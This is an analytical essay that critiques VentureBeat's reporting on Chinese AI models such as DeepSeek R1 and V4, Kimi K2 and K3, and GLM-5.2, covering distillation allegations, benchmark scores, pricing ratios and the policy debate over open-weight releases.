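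Anthropic reported that it had traced the accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. This is more specific than anything OpenAI disclosed in January 2025, but it comes from a competitor's private records, which outsiders cannot check. It also concerns Claude, so it does not confirm Franzen's claim about GPT-4o.

The US government then took up the issue. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that in April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that only appear to match American ones. A State Department cable later named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'*.

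On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cyber-defence agency CISA issued a joint advisory against six Chinese companies. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the companies allegedly spread their requests over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers to avoid detection. The advisory alleges that this went on "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction.

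The advisory is the first of these government documents to tie distillation to R1. According to SecureWorld, the models that DeepSeek allegedly copied to train R1 and V3 were Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1, previews of Gemini 2.5, several versions of GPT-4, GPT-5 and Grok 4. But all of these except some of the GPT-4 versions came out after R1, starting with Claude 3.7 in February 2025. DeepSeek may have used the later models for updates that kept the names R1 and V3, but they can't have contributed to the model that Franzen reviewed.

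The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. At the prices DeepSeek would have paid, that cost was probably small. If o1 had written all 200,000 of R1's non-reasoning samples, at 1,000 tokens each and $60 per million tokens, the bill would have been $12,000. The agencies' complaint makes more sense if "cost" means what American companies spent developing the models that DeepSeek allegedly copied.

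China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. It also defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. The agencies agree that distillation is often legitimate, but they object to fake accounts and to breaking the providers' terms of use on a very large scale. American developers are in an awkward position because they face lawsuits for training on copyrighted work, as CyberScoop notes. In July, Beijing had accused American developers of training on Chinese models' outputs, according to *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

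Franzen's business readers may also be affected. The advisory recommends that providers quietly give worse answers to accounts they suspect of distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* warns that a wrongly suspected customer would have no way of knowing. The accusations have continued since the advisory. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation.

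If R1 did depend heavily on American models, that should not reassure investors in American AI companies, because it would mean that a competitor can wait for OpenAI to spend billions and then reproduce much of the result cheaply. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations drew this conclusion in *DeepSeek* (Froman, 2025), writing that being first with this generation of models may bring only a limited advantage.

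### ChatGPT's extra features

The product comparison was the part of the article that Franzen could test himself, and it was largely accurate for January 2025. DeepSeek's app accepted photographs but could only extract text from them. ChatGPT could interpret the pictures, and Franzen had used it to help repair his bicycle and maintain his air conditioner. It could also hold spoken conversations and generate images, including the one at the top of his article.

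However, this compares a product with a model. ChatGPT generated its pictures with DALL·E 3, which is separate from o1. A company using R1 through an API can likewise add another developer's image or voice model, so the gap mattered more to people choosing an app than to software developers. Franzen also left out DeepSeek's lead in combining reasoning with web search, which he had praised four days earlier.

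Franzen expected DeepSeek to add voice and vision eventually. The company took a step in that direction the same day by releasing Janus Pro, an open model for working with images, which DeepSeek said beat DALL·E 3 on image-generation benchmarks. Users had to download it separately, so it did not add these features to the app. In October 2025 DeepSeek released another separate model, DeepSeek-OCR, which reads documents from images.

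### Nvidia after the crash

Franzen was right that the panic was premature, at least for chipmakers. Technology shares recovered part of their losses within the week, as Froman noted. The 17% fall left Nvidia worth about $2.9 trillion, but in October 2025 it became the first company worth more than $5 trillion. That month Meta raised its spending plan to $70–72 billion, from the $60–65 billion that had looked extravagant in January.

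His reasons explain only part of the recovery. He pointed out that DeepSeek would need many of the same chips to add voice and vision, but most of his case concerned R1's origins and ChatGPT's features, which have little to do with how many chips the world buys. Gelsinger and OpenAI's staff came closer to explaining it by arguing that efficiency would not reduce the demand for computing. Nvidia's recovery is also less reassuring for OpenAI than for chipmakers, because Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model, while OpenAI has to persuade customers to pay more than the open model costs.

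## May 2025 to December 2026: Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek V4

VentureBeat covered later major Chinese releases much as it had covered R1, focusing mainly on performance and price. Franzen wrote at least two of these reports, one on DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and one on GLM-5.2 that June. The site's articles on R1-0528 and Kimi K2 Thinking show no author, so the judgments in them may not be his.

### R1-0528 and Qwen3-Max

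DeepSeek released an updated R1, called R1-0528, in May 2025. According to DeepSeek figures reported by VentureBeat, its accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 70% to 87.5%. It also used more tokens to reason through each question, 23,000 instead of 12,000. At $2.19 per million output tokens, this raised the cost of an answer from about 2.6 cents to 5 cents. The input price VentureBeat gave, $0.14, is again almost certainly the rate for cached input.

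*Qwen3-Max arrives in preview with 1 trillion parameters* (2025), a report from September 2025, survives on a blog without a named author or outlet. It says that Alibaba's Qwen team released a series of open models over the summer, followed by its largest model yet, which Alibaba offered only through an API. According to a summary of VentureBeat's *Qwen3.8-Max arrives with a bold claim*, no model of Qwen's Max class had been available to download before the summer of 2026. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison notes that Alibaba had kept Qwen 3.7 Max closed as recently as May, and relays a theory that a speech by Xi Jinping in favour of open source changed the company's mind (Willison, 2026).

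### Kimi K2 Thinking and the "collapsed" gap

Moonshot, founded in 2023, released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. The model has about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and can make 200 to 300 tool calls, such as web searches, in a row without human help. VentureBeat wrote that the gap between closed and open models had "effectively collapsed" for high-end reasoning and coding. It asked why a business would keep paying for GPT-5 or Claude if a free Chinese model did as well or better.

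VentureBeat called the benchmarks third-party, but it took the main scores from Moonshot. K2 Thinking's clearest lead was on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. It scored 60.2%, against 54.9% for GPT-5 and 24.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GPQA Diamond, it led GPT-5 by 1.2 points, or two or three questions out of 198. On SWE-bench Verified, its 71.3% was behind both GPT-5 (74.9%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (77.2%). VentureBeat printed only K2 Thinking's score on that test and wrote that the model beat GPT-5 throughout.

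K2 Thinking's score of 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, also needs a qualification, because Moonshot let the model use tools. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ran the exam without tools and measured 22.3% for K2 Thinking and 26.5% for GPT-5. On its overall index, K2 Thinking scored 67 and GPT-5 scored 68.

"Effectively collapsed" was therefore a fair description of the overall scores, at least compared with GPT-5, which was then three months old. The independent results contradicted VentureBeat's stronger claims that open models had moved into "outright leadership" and that K2 Thinking was the best reasoning model available.

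The question about paying was also based on too many assumptions. VentureBeat put K2 Thinking's price an order of magnitude below GPT-5's, but its own figures per million tokens are $0.60 for input and $2.50 for output, against $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5. A million tokens of each would cost $3.10 with K2 Thinking and $11.25 with GPT-5, which is 3.6 times as much. Downloading K2 Thinking is free, but its trillion parameters take up about 500 gigabytes even at half a byte each, so most companies would have to pay someone to host it. VentureBeat also left out censorship and security, as it had with R1-0528, although these are among the reasons a company might prefer an American supplier.

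VentureBeat also suggested that the best reasoning systems might now come from efficient research groups rather than companies with giant data centres, but it gave no figure for Moonshot's spending. Moonshot still needed a great many chips despite its efficient design. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that eight months after VentureBeat's article, the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after announcing its next big model because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

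### DeepSeek V4: scores and prices

Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4 arrives with near state-of-the-art intelligence*, was more careful. DeepSeek had released a preview of V4 the night before, and its tables compared the larger version, V4 Pro, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both already had successors. Franzen collected the successors' published scores and compared them with V4 Pro's at its highest reasoning setting.

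| Benchmark | What it tests | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | doctoral-level science | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | hard academic questions | 37.7% | 41.4% | 46.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | the same, with tools | 48.2% | 52.2% | 54.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | command-line tasks | 67.9% | 82.7% | 69.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software engineering | 55.4% | 58.6% | 64.3% |
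| BrowseComp | finding facts on the web | 83.4% | 84.4% | 79.3% |
| MCP Atlas | using software tools | 73.6% | 75.3% | 79.1% |

GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro on all seven tests, and Claude Opus 4.7 leads it on six. Most of GPT-5.5's leads are under five points, but its lead on Terminal-Bench is almost 15. Franzen concluded that V4 did not overtake either model and that the main news was its price. The scores come from the companies' own tables, so the smallest differences mean little.

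V4 Pro cost $1.74 per million tokens of new input and $3.48 per million of output, or $5.22 for a million of each. The same amounts cost $30 with Claude Opus 4.7 and $35 with GPT-5.5. Claude cost 5.7 times as much as V4 Pro, and GPT-5.5 cost 6.7 times as much, so the "1/6th" in the headline is accurate.

The larger ratios further down the article are less reliable. Franzen wrote that with cached input V4 Pro cost about an eighth as much as Claude and a tenth as much as GPT-5.5, but he used the cached price for DeepSeek and the full price for its rivals. All these ratios also depend on each model writing the same number of tokens, and V4 Pro earned its scores in the mode that reasons longest. If it needed twice as much output as Claude for the same work, it would cost $8.70 to Claude's $30, and its advantage would shrink to 3.4 times. Franzen compared DeepSeek with the most expensive American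 models, but his price list also includes two that were cheaper than V4 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast at $0.70 and Gemini 3 Flash at $3.50.

### How DeepSeek built V4

Much of V4's saving comes from how it handles long texts. To produce each new token, a language model uses stored data about the earlier ones, so memory and computing grow with the length of the text. V4 compresses this data. With a million tokens of text, it needs 10% as much memory for the data as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and 27% as much computing per token.

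To train V4, DeepSeek first trained specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, using the group-comparison method from R1, and then distilled them into a single model. In this kind of distillation, the single model (the student) generates its own answers, and training penalises it for tokens to which the specialist assigns a low probability. Training minimises the reverse KL divergence, the average, over the student's own output, of log *p*(student) − log *p*(specialist). In his heading for this passage, Franzen confuses the specialists with the small sub-networks inside a mixture-of-experts model.

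He also wrote that DeepSeek had proved that clever architecture can replace sheer computing power, but by his own figures DeepSeek used more computing as well as improving its architecture. V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly three times as many as V3 needed.

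### How far behind V4 was

In its technical paper, which Willison quotes, DeepSeek places V4 Pro slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and estimates that it trails the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months". Franzen left this estimate out, though it would have supported his cautious reading of the scores. CAISI put the gap at about eight months.

The consultancy Trivium China judged in *DeepSeek's latest model underwhelms* (2026) that V4 clearly lagged the leading American models and might not even beat the best Chinese ones. Franzen had called V4 "clearly the strongest open-weight model", citing among others the testing firm Vals AI, which ranked it first among open models on a coding benchmark. Any lead V4 had among open models was gone by the summer, when Artificial Analysis gave it 44 points on its index, behind GLM-5.2 at 51 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 57, according to *DeepSeek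 Pushes the Frontier Again*.

### Huawei's chips

Franzen gave a section of the article to V4's support for Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips, under a heading about breaking Nvidia's "stranglehold". A mixture-of-experts model is too large for one chip, so engineers spread its sub-networks over many chips and must move data between them. DeepSeek had tested its method for doing this on Ascend chips. Franzen reported that the method made the model run 1.5 to 1.73 times faster on hardware other than Nvidia's, and he saw it as a blueprint for AI that US export controls could not easily disrupt. He added that DeepSeek said it had also trained V4 on legally licensed Nvidia chips.

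The speed-up shows that DeepSeek's software used the hardware well, but not how Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's. Running a finished model is also much easier than training one, and DeepSeek still relied on Nvidia for at least part of the training.

V4's launch was more significant commercially than technically. Huawei promised the model its "full support", as Gordon (2026) notes in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its 'Sputnik moment'* (2026) reports that DeepSeek worked with Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon to prepare V4 for their hardware, and gave Nvidia and AMD no early access. Western chipmakers normally get access first. If Chinese customers can run good models on Chinese chips, export controls will do less to limit the use of AI in China, even if they still slow training.

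### Whether the benefits outweigh the risks

At the end of the V4 article, Franzen discussed open models in general. He mentioned concern in Washington about distillation, and fears that people might use open models, or jailbroken proprietary ones, to make weapons and commit terrorism. He accepted that these were potential risks but thought the benefits, which included access for everyone and low costs for business, were far greater. To support this view, he compared open models to search engines and the internet, which had also widened access to information and brought risks.

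A better argument for open models is that no supplier or government can withdraw a model that a customer has already downloaded. Franzen's June article on GLM-5.2 gave an example. According to The Executive Brief's summary, *GLM-5.2 crushes GPT-5.5 on long-horizon coding*, the Trump administration had just barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic had responded by taking it offline for everybody. Open models also keep a few companies from deciding who may use the technology, as a supporter argued in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

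The danger of a release depends on how much it adds to what attackers can already do. V4 probably added little, because it was months behind the best proprietary models, which people also jailbreak.

The case against release starts with the weakness of Franzen's comparison to a search engine. A search engine finds what somebody has already published, and its owner can remove a result or block a user. A capable model can work out new steps for a particular attacker and correct the mistakes. Once people have downloaded it, neither the developer nor a government can undo the release, even if it turns out to be a mistake, and anyone who hosts the model can get round its safeguards.

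The argument that a release adds little also gets weaker as open models improve. In September 2026 Anthropic tested several models on 100 tasks that involved attacking flawed programs. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, took full control of what the program did next in 4% of trials. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, did so in 6%, and the older GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did, according to the passage Willison quotes. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and both rates are low. But a Chinese competitor had a dangerous ability about five months after one of the most advanced American models. In May Amodei had put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

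Franzen's conclusion was reasonable for V4 in April 2026, because better models were already on sale, but it does not follow for open models in general. Whether a release is safe depends on what that model can do, which the comparison with search engines cannot show.

### The gap in late 2026

On 16 June, Franzen (2026) covered GLM-5.2, the next strong Chinese model, in *Z.ai's open-weights GLM-5.2 beats GPT-5.5*. The Executive Brief gives GLM-5.2 a score of 62.1 on SWE-Bench Pro, against 58.6 for GPT-5.5. Eight weeks earlier, V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by three points on the same test. GPT-5.5 still led on command-line tasks, 84 to 81. At its highest setting, GLM-5.2 generated nearly 85,000 tokens per task, at a cost of about 37 cents. A lower setting halved that with a small loss in performance.

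Franzen does not appear to have written about Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July. VentureBeat's report, *China's Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3, the largest open-source model ever* (Nuñez, 2026), is by a colleague. Franzen was still writing for the site at the end of August, when he wrote *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026), about software for running AI agents.

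Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came closest to the American leaders. On 23 October Willison reported that Artificial Analysis had scored it at 55. Only Claude Opus 5.5 was higher, at 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all had 53. No open model had ever ranked so high against the proprietary ones. Moonshot released the weights in November, as People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) confirms. American companies have brought out newer models since, so the ranking is a snapshot from October. (The scores are not comparable with the summer's, when the older K3 had 57. Artificial Analysis seems to have revised its index.)

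The index combines tests of economically useful work, and Chinese models do worse on other kinds of tests. In the British and American government tests in July, K3 finished far fewer steps of a simulated cyber-attack than the best American models. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that it was also well behind in mathematics. In late 2026 the gap was perhaps a few months at most on ordinary office and coding work, and probably wider on the hardest technical work.

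As the best Chinese models improved, their price advantage shrank. The table gives the cost of a million new input tokens plus a million output tokens.

| Date | Chinese model | Price | American model | Price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | $2.74 | o1 | $75.00 | 27 |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | $3.10 | GPT-5 | $11.25 | 3.6 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $5.22 | GPT-5.5 | $35.00 | 6.7 |
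| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | $5.80 | GPT-5.5 | $35.00 | 6.0 |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | $12.00 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $24.00 | 2.0 |

K3.1 Pro costs the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Moonshot's licences have also become stricter. K2's licence only required very large users to display the model's name, but K3's requires companies that sell access to models and take in more than $20 million a year to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot.

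The large savings now come from smaller models. Artificial Analysis measured the cost of a whole task, which accounts for some models writing more than others. The July version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost about three cents a task, while every model that scored higher cost between 40 cents and $3. In August, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which can run on a good laptop, scored one point below DeepSeek's latest V4 Pro, which is more than 60 times its size.

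The head of the software company Kong told Axios in July that use of open-weight models had surged over the previous quarter because the flagship models were too expensive. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, switched to Kimi K3 for much of his daily work within days of its launch, according to AsiaOne's *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026). MarketWatch reports that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. These individual cases, mostly from technology companies, do not show what share of American businesses use Chinese models.

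They do suggest an answer to the question VentureBeat asked in November 2025. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries and leave 5% to OpenAI or Anthropic. The American labs could survive that if the 5% is the work customers will pay most for. Thompson (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, expects the labs to be fine and is more worried that the United States lacks good open models of its own.
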